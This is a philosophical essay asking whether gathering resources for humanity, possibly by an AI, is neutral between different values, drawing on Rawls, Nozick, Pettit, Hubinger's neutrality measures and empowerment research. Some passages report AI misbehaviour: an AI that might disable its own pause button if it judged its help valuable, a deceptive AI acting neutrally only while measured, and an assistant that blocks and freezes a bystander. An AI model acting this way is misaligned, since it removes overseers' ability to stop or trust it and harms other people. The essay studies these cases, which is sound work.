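Kis answers that people can destroy a way of life without judging against it. He describes a community in which those with a surplus give to those who are short. One year, some people with a surplus sell part of it, each expecting the others to keep giving. If enough people do this, those who are short have to borrow, and then have no surplus to give in later years. The system of gifts collapses although nobody wanted to end it. People may also refuse to join a commune inside a market society because it would cut them off from opportunities outside. They might have accepted a society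 organised entirely as a commune, but they never had that choice. If Kis is right, the later popularity of a way of life is weak evidence that the starting conditions were fair to its rivals.

Rawls later changed his justification for the primary goods. He had first described them as things a rational person wants whatever her aims. In work that includes *Social Unity and Primary Goods* (1982), he treated them as things people need as citizens to develop and use two capacities: to form, revise and pursue an idea of the good, and to understand and act on fair terms of cooperation. In *The Priority of Right and Ideas of the Good* (1988), he said it was a misunderstanding to think that his conception of justice was arbitrarily biased in favour of individualism.

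The new justification is easier to defend because it rests on a weaker claim. The ascetic is a counterexample to the claim that everybody wants more wealth whatever their aims, but not to the claim that citizens need a decent share of it. Still, she has no reason to accept the second claim unless she also accepts Rawls's ideal of citizenship. Rawls acknowledged this limitation in *Justice as Fairness*, where he wrote that his conception starts from within a certain political tradition.

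Kis objects that, with this solution, Rawls's theory can no longer explain why constitutional democracy is better than its rivals. According to Kis, Rawls also relied on democratic institutions to gradually weaken the moral and religious views that conflict with them, until people who held the remaining views could all accept the same political principles. Even if Rawls was right, such agreement would not show that the primary goods were neutral between the views people held at the start, because some of those views would have lost their supporters.

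### Neutral aims and uneven effects

Part of the dispute is about what neutrality requires. Kymlicka distinguished neutrality in a policy's justification from neutrality in its consequences, and thought Rawls needed only the first. Joseph Raz, who rejected political neutrality altogether, described a much more demanding standard. Under that standard, a neutral state would give people equal opportunities to choose any conception of the good, "with an equal prospect of realizing it" (quoted in Lehning 1990, *Liberalism and Capabilities*).

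Hardly any government could meet that standard, since some ways of life are expensive and others need thousands of willing participants. Lehning asks only for a reasonable opportunity to realise one's conception of the good. In 1988, Rawls asked for equal opportunity, but only for permissible conceptions, meaning those that respect the principles of justice. He claimed neutrality of aim for his theory but abandoned neutrality of effect, because he thought even just institutions would influence which ways of life gained followers.

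Alan Patten has proposed an intermediate standard, neutrality of treatment. A government meets it by being equally accommodating to rival views, even if some then do better than others. Equal grants to two churches could meet this standard even if one congregation doubled and the other closed.

These standards lead to different verdicts on the earlier policy that raised humanity's resources from 20 to 200. Its effects were not neutral, since the increase was good for view A, on which more is always better, made no difference to B, on which 20 is enough, and was bad for C, on which humanity should take less. Giving each view's adherents a third of the 200 units would treat them alike, but C would still do badly. Even if C's adherents left their share unused, humanity would be using about 133 units, and C's score would be 16.7, down from the original 28.

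The policy does better on neutrality of aim, because its defenders can say that nobody yet knows which view is right. But this doesn't justify gathering 200 units when 40 would be twice what B requires. A defender could say that stopping at 40 would be a terrible loss if A is correct. That reply judges the stakes by A's values, and C's adherents could argue in the same way against going past 20. So the defence can be neutral in aim about keeping options open without being neutral about how much to gather.

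### How a group can gain resources and lose ground

Rawls's critics mostly worried about people whom additional resources would not help. Uneven benefit can be a problem even if the resources help everyone.

If humanity eventually settles on a single view and acts on it, the fact that resources help view A more than view B need not be a problem. If that view is B, people will have more than they need, and it will not matter that the excess would have been more useful under A. The problem arises if people still disagree after gathering the resources and have to strike a deal.

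Suppose settlers want to build on 100 units of new land, gardeners want to leave it wild, and the two groups must divide it. If they can't agree, each group gets only what it can secure alone. If they agree, each gets that amount plus half of whatever remains. Both groups then grow stronger by gathering resources, but the settlers gain more because their projects produce further resources.

| Situation | Settlers alone | Gardeners alone | Land to divide | Settlers' share | Gardeners' share |
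|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before gathering | 20 | 20 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| After gathering, same land | 60 | 25 | 100 | 67.5 | 32.5 |
| After gathering, more land | 60 | 25 | 160 | 97.5 | 62.5 |

The gathering lets the gardeners secure 25 units on their own instead of 20, so it helps them in the sense that the usefulness premise requires. But if the amount of land to divide stays the same, they end up with 32.5 units instead of 50, because the settlers have less to lose if the two groups fail to agree. If the gathering also makes more land available, as in the last row, the gardeners end up with more land than before, despite getting a smaller proportion of it.

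Whether a group loses out therefore depends largely on whether the thing people disagree about can grow. The supply of energy and living space can grow, so a group may still get everything it wants even as its share shrinks. But there is only one Earth to preserve or develop, and a law that binds everybody can't be based on two conflicting principles. On questions like these, a group with less bargaining power may lose.

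Rawls could ignore relative gains because the people behind his veil of ignorance feel no envy and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, care about the absolute amount of primary goods they receive, whatever others get. The veil also prevents them from using their bargaining strength. People who gather resources first and then return to the question of values will have no veil, so they will know what they want and what they own.

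### Hubinger's test

In *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification* (2019), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger looks for a way to measure uneven benefit in AI systems. He imagines dividing a system into an objective and an optimisation procedure, which works out how to achieve the objective. He calls the procedure value-neutral if people with different objectives could all use it without any of them gaining an advantage over the rest.

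To measure this, take a set Y of objectives and let the procedure f work for each objective y in turn. Write V(y, f) for the value that y can then expect, and V(y, nothing) for the value it can expect if the system does nothing. Hubinger's measure is:

neutrality(f, Y) = standard deviation of [V(y, f) − V(y, nothing)] across all y in Y

The standard deviation shows how far the gains typically lie from their average. If three objectives gain 5 points each, the standard deviation is zero, which means perfect neutrality. If they gain 9, 5 and 1, the average is still 5 but the standard deviation is about 3.3. A higher number means a *less* neutral procedure, despite the name.

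Hubinger had a practical use in mind for value-neutrality. Human overseers may find it hard to judge some of the strategies an AI needs in order to compete. If the AI could show that a strategy was value-neutral, the overseers could approve it without the usual evaluation.

The formula assumes that a point means the same for every objective, which is hard to arrange. A commenter pointed out that some goals respond to effort much more than others. A perfectly impartial procedure would still look heavily biased, because it would produce many paperclips for one user and no perpetual motion machines for another.

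Hubinger's later post, *Operationalizing compatibility with strategy stealing* (2020), avoids this difficulty by ranking actions instead of adding up gains. If a system does as well for a goal as a random pick from the best eighth of possible actions, it has three bits of optimisation power for that goal, because halving the set of actions three times leaves an eighth. Hubinger calls a system compatible with strategy-stealing if it has roughly the same number of bits for all the goals that people might want it to pursue.

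He gives the example of an AI that tries to do whatever Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asks. The AI is much better at making money for Google than at putting the world in a good state, though Pichai wants both. Pichai might give it a lot of flexible power to make money, without realising that his other values will lose out in the long run. He might also feel forced to do this because competitors use similar systems. The balance between Pichai's own values shifts even though the AI is obedient and the money is flexible.

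The ranking method works poorly for people like the adherents of B, who consider all further outcomes equally good once humanity has 20 units. A huge number of actions then tie for first place, so an ordinary action can look highly optimised. Hubinger notes that goals that rate a wide range of outcomes equally cause this problem. He suggests excluding them by requiring that choosing from a smaller and better set of actions always improves the result. But a test with that condition would leave out people who want enough and no more, who are among those with most reason to doubt that gathering resources is neutral.

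Hubinger's test also puts the AI to work for each goal separately, whereas option preservation uses a single policy of gathering resources for everybody. When working for C, the AI would leave resources alone, so it could pass the test even if the single policy favoured A. A test of that policy would have to compare how the same gathering affects each view.

We can rescale each of the three views' scores so that its best and worst outcomes, with between 0 and 200 units, are one point apart. Increasing resources from 20 to 200 units then raises A's score by 0.9 points, leaves B's unchanged and lowers C's by 0.9. The standard deviation of these changes is about 0.73. If people who settled on C could restore the earlier situation without giving anything up, C's loss would disappear, but the standard deviation would still be about 0.42 because A would still gain and the others would not. The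 exact figures depend on the choice of scale, which is open to dispute.

Hubinger offered his 2019 measure only as a starting point. To calculate it, developers would need to know how the system will perform in situations they can't sample in advance. The set Y would also have to contain every value people care about. Another commenter worried that a deceptive AI might act neutrally only while it was being measured. Hubinger replied that the measure concerns the system's internal algorithm, not its output, but he agreed that an AI able to plan ahead might still find a way to cheat.

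### From citizens to humanity

Defenders of option preservation could borrow Rawls's later strategy. They could argue that humanity needs safety, food, education, free discussion and plenty of time in order to reflect well, and stop claiming that resources are useful whatever people's aims. This justification would be neutral in aim between most views of the good, since ascetics and socialists also need food and discussion to reflect well. It would not be neutral towards everyone, because people who think that scripture or tradition has already settled what is good may see no need for more reflection.

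However, this argument supports gathering only a limited amount. People need some food and some libraries in order to reflect, and perhaps a defence against anyone who would take these away, but they don't obviously need the resources of a galaxy. Defenders of gathering much more must either return to the claim that more is useful whatever people's aims, which Rawls gave up, or argue that rivals will take whatever humanity leaves. In the second case, the amount to gather depends on the rivals rather than on what people need for reflection.

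In Rawls's theory, people agree on principles for dividing the benefits before anyone accumulates anything, and institutions continue to hold those who become rich to these principles. Under option preservation, people gather resources first and choose many of the principles later. Those who gained most could then have a large say in the choice, which is the kind of advantage that Rawls designed the veil of ignorance to remove. Defenders could reduce the problem by fixing some rights and shares at the outset, but they would have to settle those questions of justice now.

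Finally, Rawls was writing for citizens of constitutional democracies, who he thought shared some basic political ideas. He promised fair opportunities only to views that respected the principles of justice. Humanity has no comparable agreement. Somebody would still have to decide which views deserve a fair opportunity, and people disagree about that for some of the same reasons that made them want to postpone choosing values.

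## Which values are harmed by the gathering itself?

A fair division of the gathered resources does not address objections to how humanity got them. The defence therefore needs its premise of harmless gathering, which is that acquiring the resources does no serious harm by the standard of any goal people might endorse on reflection. The premise is false if acquiring them does serious harm by the standard of even one such goal. The most likely candidates are goals about how people may acquire things, freedom from other people's power, untouched nature and the prevention of suffering.

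### Taking things the wrong way

The philosopher Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), treated rights as side constraints, limits on what people may do in pursuit of any goal. If stealing one set of keys would prevent five burglaries, someone trying to minimise theft should steal them, but someone who treats the ban on theft as a side constraint should not, even though more thefts will follow. An AI that stole a data centre for its users would break this constraint, however much good they later did with the computing power.

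Nozick also thought that whether people are entitled to what they hold depends on how they got it. They must have claimed it fairly when nobody owned it, received it from a willing owner, or obtained it as redress for an earlier wrong. So two societies could have the same distribution of wealth, but only one be just. This history-dependent value is common. Most people think a thief should return a stolen painting even if he would take better care of it than its owner.

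The natural reply is to limit how the AI gathers resources. Its designers can forbid theft, fraud and threats, and still let it earn, trade, invent and build. That answers much of the objection, and it is more convincing than saying that few people hold the view, since nearly everyone objects to theft. But the designers then have to decide what counts as fair acquisition. One person is satisfied if the AI buys land from its legal owner, while another considers the land stolen because the title goes back to a conquest.

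Unowned things, such as asteroids, are harder still. Nozick adapted a condition from John Locke, under which people may claim an unowned thing only if this leaves nobody worse off than if it had stayed free for all to use. So nobody may claim the only waterhole in a desert and charge whatever he likes. People who think the Moon belongs to all humanity would reject a private claim to it even if the claim made nobody worse off. If an AI left all contested property alone, a few determined objectors could stop it from using most of the Solar System.

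An AI might take resources first and pay for them later. Nozick allowed this for unowned things, as long as the payment makes up for what others lose. He was more reluctant about things that already belong to somebody, partly because the owner might have negotiated a higher price. If a field is worth 100 to a farmer and 500 to the AI's users, taking it and paying her 100 leaves her as well off as before, but she might have sold it for 300. He also thought people would live in fear of some acts even if they knew they would be paid afterwards.

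### Control over other people

In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit defined freedom as the absence of domination. One person dominates another if she can interfere in the other's choices whenever she likes, whether or not she ever does. A slave with a kind master may do as he pleases all his life, but only because the master lets him. By this standard, a group that acquires overwhelming control to keep humanity's options open harms everyone else as soon as it has that control, whatever it does next.

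Control over other people comes at their expense, but other kinds of control can grow for everybody at once, as control over disease has with vaccines.

Some AI researchers train assistants to increase a person's influence without knowing her goals, much as Christiano's user asks for flexible influence. They call this influence empowerment, and measure it by how much a person's actions affect the situations she ends up in. In a fully predictable world, someone who can reach eight different situations has three bits of empowerment, because picking one of eight takes three yes-or-no choices.

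Earlier experiments of this type mostly involved one assistant and one person. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) added a bystander. In its simulations, a user, a bystander and an assistant share a small grid with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each earn a reward for reaching a star, in some versions after touching a key. Both can stand on the star at once, so they aren't competing. The assistant doesn't know either person's goal. It learns by trial and error to raise the user's score on one of four measures: an estimate of empowerment, the number of situations the user could reach, or one of two statistics for how varied those situations are.

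The researchers also changed what the assistant could do. In one version it walked around pushing and pulling boxes, in another it could only push them, and in a third it had no body and could move any box. The bystander lost influence in every version, whichever measure the assistant was maximising. In the first version, the assistant pushed a box into a corridor the bystander needed, although it could have helped the user just as much by stepping aside. In a fourth, it could also freeze the bystander for four steps, and it did so more and more often during training, although nothing in its objective referred to the bystander.

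Yang and colleagues then moved the key and the star to make 110 layouts of the first version. An assistant that maximised the user's empowerment reduced the bystander's in 106 of them. However, all 110 had the same walls, which the researchers had designed with a corridor too narrow for two. They say the effect requires a bottleneck like this, so the figure doesn't show how often it would happen in a hospital or an economy. But the experiment shows that one person's gain in influence can harm another even when their goals don't conflict, if both depend on the same passage.

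The obvious remedy is to have the assistant maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. In the 106 layouts where the bystander had lost influence, this change increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest, but it significantly reduced the user's reward. A group that gathers influence with everybody in mind should likewise expect to gather less for itself. A simple sum would still let an assistant reduce one person's empowerment if another's increased enough.

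Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a measure that rules out the worst of these trades. For each goal a person might have, they take the probability that she would achieve it. With the settings they used in their simulation, they square these probabilities and add them up to get X, roughly the number of goals she can reliably reach. Two options that are certain to work give X = 2. A choice between two coin tosses, with four possible results at a probability of 1/2 each, gives only X = 1. At any one moment, the AI ranks situations for a group by:

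group score = −(1/X₁ + 1/X₂ + ...)

A score closer to zero is better. The table applies the formula to two people whose options are all certain to work.

| Situation | First person's options | Second person's options | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both have few options | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| The first loses her last choice | 1 | 1,000 | −1.001 |
| Both have many options | 100 | 100 | −0.02 |
| The first loses 40 options | 60 | 1,000 | −0.0177 |
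| The first loses half her options | 50 | 1,000,000 | −0.020001 |

If both people start with two options, no gain to the second can make up for reducing the first to one. But if both start with 100, the score improves when the first loses 40 and the second gains 900. The first can lose almost half her options if the second gains enough. The penalty for inequality guarantees people a minimum but allows large gaps above it.

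It also misses part of what worries Pettit. X depends on what the AI and other people will probably do, so a master who could interfere but almost certainly won't has little effect on his slave's score. Heitzig and Potham expect that their AI would usually keep its pause button working, but might disable it if it considered its own help valuable enough. People might achieve more of their goals as a result, but they would owe this to an AI acting as a kind master. In a simulation with one person, the AI learned in all five training runs to fetch a key, unlock a door and get out of the person's way. Having only one person meant the simulation could not test the penalty for inequality.

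Defenders can best answer Pettit by spreading control while they gather it, and by setting up courts, vetoes and audits that the newly powerful can't disable. Giving people money instead would not answer him, because a slave who becomes rich is still under a master's control. Handing back control later would end the domination, but the people waiting for it have no way to make that happen.

### Leaving places alone

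Some people object to the harm that gathering resources does to places. *Is the Solar System a Wilderness or a Construction Site?* (2025) describes several proposals to keep sites beyond Earth as intact as possible, with the US Wilderness Act and the Antarctic Treaty as precedents. Under these proposals, humans have obligations to planets and moons, and interference by robots counts as well as interference by astronauts. By that standard, a mine on an untouched moon is a loss even if people use the metal well and later fill in the hole.

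A defender can reply that humanity should set aside reserves before it starts gathering. In *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?*, Elvis and Milligan (2019) propose that as long as economic growth remains exponential, humanity should use no more than one-eighth of the Solar System's exploitable materials and leave the rest as wilderness.

They chose one-eighth because exponential growth would use up the rest quickly. If use grows by 3.5 per cent a year, roughly the rate for iron since the start of the Industrial Revolution, it doubles every 20 years. From one-eighth, it reaches a quarter after 20 years, half after 40 and everything after 60. They estimate that a space economy growing at this rate would take about 400 years to reach one-eighth. People would then have 60 years to stop growth they had been used to for centuries. The Kuiper Belt, beyond Neptune, may hold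 ten times as much material as the asteroid belt, but that would add only about 60 years. The Oort cloud of comets, much further out, might add another 80.

The limit would still let people use an eighth of the iron in the asteroid belt, which is more than a million times Earth's known reserves. Elvis and Milligan want people to agree on it early, because restrictions are easier to introduce before anyone has a stake in opposing them. This is a reason not to gather first and decide later, at least for wilderness.

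In the earlier example with three views, an eighth of 200 units is 25. View A, on which more is always better, would score 25 instead of 200. View B, which needs only 20 units, would still be fully satisfied. View C, on which humanity should take less, would score 27.5, barely below its original 28. Reserves can therefore satisfy C almost completely, but they greatly lower A's score.

Elvis and Milligan mainly worry about running out of resources, and their proposal differs from what a defender of untouched nature would want. They would allow visitors and some contamination in the wilderness. They think humanity might reasonably drop the limit if growth stopped being exponential. They would also let people use more of one region in return for using less of a comparable one. Somebody who cares about how much of the Solar System stays wild could accept all of this, but somebody who thinks humans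 should leave each moon alone could not. Even choosing what to protect means sending spacecraft to look. At the current rate of missions, visiting each of the nearly 200 round worlds once would take 130 years, and by then none would be strictly untouched.

### Expansion and the scale of suffering

People who care above all about preventing suffering have a different reason to fear expansion. If humanity settles a thousand planets like Earth and the proportion of miserable lives stays the same, there will be about a thousand times as many miserable lives. In their view, the extra happy lives do little or nothing to make up for that.

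Defenders of option preservation can say that our descendants will be wiser and can decide not to expand into space. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, accept that this option has value but argue that the value is small. To stay at home for moral reasons, people would need good values, a sound understanding of what expansion would bring, and enough coordination to stop every group that wanted to leave. People like that would probably settle space fairly humanely if they did expand. Most of the expected harm comes from futures controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, who would not use the option.

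Brauner and Grosse-Holz illustrate this with invented values for the settlement of space.

| View that turns out to be right | Indifferent agents in control | Good agents in control |
|---|---|---|
| Suffering-focused | −100 | −10, or 0 if they can decline to expand |
| Balanced | −5 | 100 |

The calculation gives each view an equal chance of being right, and each kind of agent an equal chance of being in control. If the suffering-focused view is right, the option to decline raises the expected value from −55 to −50, removing only about a tenth of the expected harm. Across all four cases, it raises the average from −3.75 to −1.25.

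These figures concern human survival, but gathering resources could make the problem worse. If ten times the resources allowed ten times the suffering, the −100 would become −1,000, while good agents who stayed at home would still score zero. More resources would then increase the harm in the futures where nobody uses the option.

Rozendal (2019) reaches a similar conclusion in *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*. The option is worth something only if a future humanity would be both able and willing to change course, and such a humanity would rarely be heading for disaster. Lukas Gloor, quoted at length in *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, similarly thinks that relying on the option ensures that people act on suffering-focused ethics "in precisely the one instance where it is least needed".

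Gloor still thinks option value considerably strengthens the case for preventing extinction, partly because our descendants may learn of harms that only they could prevent. Brauner and Grosse-Holz add that option value is greater for people whose doubts are mainly about ethics and who trust future agents to act on what they learn. That describes many supporters of option preservation, but not someone who already holds a suffering-focused view and doubts that the people in charge will share it. One commenter on *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* thought the option value argument works best when a person is keeping her own options open. Humanity is a different agent, and even after careful reflection it might accept terrible suffering for the sake of great goods, or endorse harsh punishment.

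Brauner and Grosse-Holz also give these critics some reasons to want humanity to survive. If humans don't settle space, a misaligned AI or another civilisation might do so with less concern for suffering. Humans might also find suffering elsewhere in the universe and relieve it. Using what they call wild guesses, Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate that humanity would prevent about twice as much harm as it creates. They assume a 20 per cent chance that the universe already contains things we would care about on reflection, in which case people would devote a quarter of their altruistic resources to reducing existing harm. They also assume that people will devote 40 times as many resources to altruism as to deliberate harm. They call the estimate an upper bound, and if the 20 per cent were 10 per cent, the harm prevented and the harm created would be almost equal.

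These replies support keeping humanity alive more clearly than they support gathering as many resources as possible. A defender could also propose limits on what people do with the resources, such as allowing them to accumulate wealth on Earth but banning settlement of other star systems until reflection is over. Anthony DiGiovanni gives a reason to ban settlement in particular, since civilisations separated by astronomical distances would find it very hard to coordinate afterwards. The ban would help restrain well-meaning people in a hurry, but agents who took over the resources by force would presumably ignore it.

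### What later payment can repair

Compensation works best when the thing lost is replaceable and whoever lost it is still there to accept a substitute. Most of the values above have one version that meets both conditions and another that doesn't.

| Value | What people can put right later | What they cannot change |
|---|---|---|
| Fair acquisition | Return the property or pay a price the owner accepts | Somebody took it without asking |
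| Freedom from domination | Give up the control or put it under effective checks | Others lived at the controller's mercy |
| Untouched nature | Protect other places that would have been lost | People disturbed this one |
| Preventing suffering | Prevent more suffering elsewhere | These victims suffered |

For people who care about totals, the good that resources later do can outweigh the harm of gathering them. If a project causes a million hours of suffering and its profits prevent two million, somebody who wants as little suffering as possible should approve of the combination, but somebody who thinks it wrong to make one being suffer for another's benefit will not.

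A bargain made in advance can achieve more than a later payment. Toby Ord's *Moral Trade* (2015) describes exchanges that leave the world better by the moral standards of both sides. Suppose miners plan to mine six of ten moons, but offer to mine only two if conservationists help pay for the equipment. A conservationist who wants as many untouched moons as possible gains, because eight will survive instead of four, but one with a side constraint against ever taking part in mining a moon has to refuse, because helping to pay for the equipment would be taking part.

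Consent can also remove a wrong. If the farmer sells her field, nobody has taken it from her, and there is nothing to compensate. So the defender has a good answer for constraints that depend on consent, provided the AI asks first. But people who have not settled their values may not know what to ask for. Somebody who is still wondering whether moons matter in themselves can't tell whether protecting eight moons is a fair exchange for mining two, and the mining may be over by the time she decides.

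The defender's last resort is to say that very few people hold the strict versions of these views. That may be true today of the view that every moon should be protected, but the premise also covers views that people might endorse on reflection. Brauner and Grosse-Holz list environmentalism and concern about the suffering of wild animals among the moral ideas that people came to only recently. Before either idea existed, hardly anyone would have objected to draining a marsh, though some might have done so on reflection.

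## Can values that call for restraint simply decline the surplus?

The premise of free disposal is meant for people who want humanity to live modestly but don't object to the gathering itself. They can leave the surplus alone, much as Rawls thought nobody would have to accept more primary goods. According to Pomona College's *Dworkin on Choice*, the reasoning is that an extra option helps somebody who wants it and can't hurt somebody who doesn't, because she can ignore it.

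Economists have a formal version of this idea. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who first choose a set of options and later pick one item from it. In his model, a set is always at least as good as any smaller set inside it, and two sets combined can be strictly better than either alone. For example, a traveller who doesn't know what the weather will be has reason to pack both a raincoat and a sunhat. If she already knew which one she would want, the set containing it would be as good as the two together.

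Suppose a community thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that modest use of resources is right and a 40 per cent chance that expansion is. If modest use is right, it scores 10 and expansion scores 4. If expansion is right, it scores 10 and modest use scores 3. Committing to modest use now has an expected score of 7.2, compared with 6.4 for committing to expansion. A community that keeps both options open until it knows the answer scores 10 either way. But this assumes that having an option and not taking it does not lower the score.

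### Options that tempt

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, dropped that assumption. Their example is a woman who decides in the morning that she would rather have a vegetarian lunch than a hamburger, but who will crave the hamburger by lunchtime. She can go to a vegetarian restaurant. If she goes somewhere that serves both, she may still order the vegetarian dish, but she has to resist the craving, and she would have been better off eating the same meal without it. The value of a set S to her is:

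U(S) = max[u + v] − max v, with each maximum taken over the items in S

Here u measures how good an item is by the standard she applies when she can commit in advance, and v measures how strongly it tempts her. She picks the item with the highest total of u and v. The formula then subtracts the v of the most tempting item from that total, whether or not she picks it. If she picks the most tempting item, the two v's cancel and she gets its u. If she resists, she gets the u of her choice minus the cost of self-control, which is the gap between the highest v and the v of her choice.

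Suppose a community can choose between modest use (u = 10, v = 0) and expansion (u = 4, v = 5).

| What the set contains | Highest u + v | Highest v | Value of the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest use only | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Expansion only | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Both | 10, from modest use | 5 | 5 |

With both options available, the community still chooses modest use, because its total is 10 and expansion's is 9. Outwardly, the community lives exactly as it would have without the surplus, but by its own standard that life has lost half its value. If the pull of expansion rose from 5 to 7, expansion's total would be 11 and the community would choose it. The value of the set would then fall to 4, the same as if modest use had never been available.

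Earlier economists, starting with Strotz in 1955, had explained such cases by supposing that people's preferences change, so that in the morning a person tries to stop herself from acting on the preferences she will have at lunchtime. But the woman in Gul and Pesendorfer's example has the same preferences throughout. Free disposal can therefore fail even if independence holds and gathering resources changes nobody's values.

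Uncertainty and temptation can also occur together. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini extended Kreps's model in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (2001) to allow a person to prefer commitment in some contingencies. Suppose the community that is 60 per cent confident in modest use will feel a pull of 5 towards expansion whichever view is right. If expansion is right, it gives in and loses nothing. If modest use is right, it resists, which lowers its score by 5. The expected score from keeping both options falls from 10 to 7, slightly below the 7.2 from committing to modest use. The two choices score equally at a confidence of about 58 per cent, and only communities less sure than that do better with the surplus.

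Free disposal is meant to ensure that people who favour restraint lose nothing by their own standard, so their ranking is the one that matters here. This answers defenders who object to the word "temptation" on the grounds that people drawn to expansion may be noticing something good about it, in which case u should include the pull.

It is less certain how great a burden self-control would be for a civilisation. Nobody has measured how tempting spare galaxies would be, and a society doesn't feel cravings as a person does. Its burden would be more like laws, policing and endless arguments with people who want to start using the surplus. Gul and Pesendorfer also assume that only the most tempting option matters. They acknowledge that temptations might add up, and Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009), in *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, argue that the condition behind this assumption is too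 restrictive. If temptations do add up, a galaxy with room for a thousand projects is harder to leave alone than a galaxy with room for one. The risk of giving in also grows over time. If each generation has a 5 per cent chance of giving in, the chance that at least one of the next 20 will do so is 64 per cent, and later generations may be unable to undo what it did.

### How others respond to unused power

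Even a community that feels no temptation can suffer because of what others think it might do. *Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1980) describes two armed watchmen patrolling the same building. Each is tempted to shoot on sight in case the figure in the dark is a burglar, and both would be safer if they could make an enforceable agreement to be a little slower to shoot. Schelling thought countries might likewise prefer not to have some military capabilities. A rival who fears a surprise attack has a reason to strike first, even if nobody was planning one.

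An AI that had gathered enough energy and computing power to overwhelm every other group could create the same fear, even if its users meant to leave it all idle. Rivals can count its power stations but can't verify that they will stay switched off. Schelling saw a similar difficulty with agreements to make warning systems less sensitive, because much depends on what people will decide in a future emergency. He suggested that the two sides might instead agree on forces that are useless for surprise attack. The holders of a surplus could do something similar, but they would have to give up some of the flexibility they gathered it for.

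An unused option also exposes its holder to pressure. The philosopher David Velleman, in *Against the Right to Die*, recounts Gerald Dworkin's example of a night cashier who would rather not be able to open the safe, because that ability makes him a target for robbers. When a robber points a gun at him, it is sensible for him to open the safe, but he can still wish he had never had the choice.

Dworkin (*Is more choice better than less?*, 1988) also thought that people become answerable for what they could have chosen differently. One of his cases is prenatal testing. Once parents can learn that a fetus has a congenital condition, and can end the pregnancy, having the child becomes their choice. The parents face a terrifying decision, and Pomona College course notes on the case add that they may come under social pressure to continue the pregnancy or to end it. A student in the class suggested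 that society would find it easier to disclaim responsibility for the child.

A community that lives on 20 units of resources because there are only 20 doesn't have to explain why. If it has another 180 in store, it is choosing to live that way, and it will have to justify itself to neighbours who could use the rest. Some people would welcome this, because they think that anyone who could relieve suffering and doesn't should have to explain why. Even so, the community can no longer live on 20 units without choosing to. Velleman compares such losses to receiving a dinner invitation, after which the guest can accept or refuse but can't be absent without having refused.

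Asking people first does not fully solve the problem. Velleman points out that if an invitation would put somebody in an awkward position, asking her whether she wants to be invited usually would too. An AI that asked a community whether to gather resources for it would already have ended the community's chance to go without them by default. Most invitations are welcome, and these examples don't show that extra options are generally harmful. But a defender can't establish free disposal just by pointing out that nobody has to use the surplus.

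### The friars who owned nothing

The Franciscans spent about a century trying to use goods without owning them. Francis of Assisi gave up his family's wealth, and his Rule of 1223 told his followers to own nothing, not even a house. But the order grew quickly, and its friars needed food, clothes, books and somewhere to sleep. Thirteenth-century popes arranged for the papacy to own what donors gave the order, while the friars only used it. In 1279 Pope Nicholas III called this "simple use of fact", meaning use without any legal right.

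The friars took this seriously because they thought they were following Christ. *Pope John XXII and the Michaelists*, an article on the later dispute, describes their doctrine that Christ and the apostles had renounced communal as well as individual property.

Pope John XXII attacked the arrangement in *Ad conditorem canonum*, a constitution that the encyclopedia entry *John XXII, Pope* dates to December 1322. One of the texts in the British Academy's *Papal documents relating to Franciscan poverty* returns to his argument that nobody can separate use from ownership when using a thing consumes it. A man who lends a friar his coat can get it back, but if he lets the friar eat his cheese, he has nothing left to own. John also argued that giving up property improves people only if they worry less about possessions, and he thought the friars were as anxious to acquire and keep things as before.

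The friars' defenders replied that a dinner guest eats food that belongs to somebody else. The host can take the plate away, and the guest has no right to sue. This is a good point about control, since a friar with no legal claim depended on another person's permission. It is less persuasive about resources, because a guest can eat well without owning the food.

A stricter group of friars, the Spirituals, believed their vow also required them to use little. John XXII's argument about cheese did not apply to them, since they were limiting what they consumed, but he suppressed them anyway, with help from the order's own leaders. The Inquisition had four of them burned at the stake. In 1323, in *Quum inter nonnullos*, John declared it heretical to say that Christ and his disciples had owned nothing. A year later, in *Quia quorundam*, he condemned opponents of his rulings as heretics and rebels.

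The dispute is weak evidence about temptation, because the Spirituals were defeated by force rather than comfort. It is better evidence of what declining a surplus involves. In *Ad conditorem canonum*, John also refused to keep taking ownership of most future gifts to the friars. In his view, this made the friars owners even against their will. They had been able to decline ownership only while somebody else was willing to take it. A community that asked an AI or a foundation to hold its surplus, but kept the use of it, would be in a similar position. It would own nothing on paper, but it would face an owner's temptations, and the trustee could one day hand everything back.

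### Deciding before adopting

Amish communities have had more lasting success. Each local congregation has rules for daily life, the Ordnung, which its members reaffirm before communion. When a new technology appears, the congregation considers how it would affect family and community life and tries to decide before households come to depend on it, though a few members have often tried it by then.

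The decision is often a compromise. Many congregations forbid members to own cars but let them pay a neighbour to drive. Many keep telephones out of the house but allow one in a shed by the lane, where people can call a vet but are unlikely to chat all evening. Like the woman who goes to the vegetarian restaurant, these congregations rely more on making the tempting option inconvenient or unavailable than on willpower.

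Amish restraint has survived more than a century of cars and telephones. By common estimates, more than four in five Amish children join the church as adults, and the population doubles about every 20 years. Defenders of free disposal can fairly cite this record, because the Amish live among people who use nearly every modern device. Many Amish families also own valuable land or successful businesses, so wealth has not destroyed their restraint.

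But most of the technology the Amish decline belongs to their neighbours. An Amish farmer who wants a car has to buy one where his congregation can see, which is harder than taking one of a hundred cars the congregation already owns. The restraint also brings hardship. Members who break their baptismal vows may be shunned, and those who leave can lose much of their contact with their families. Most importantly, the Amish try to decide whether to use something before they acquire it, whereas option preservation proposes acquiring first and deciding later.

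### Renouncing the surplus after gathering it

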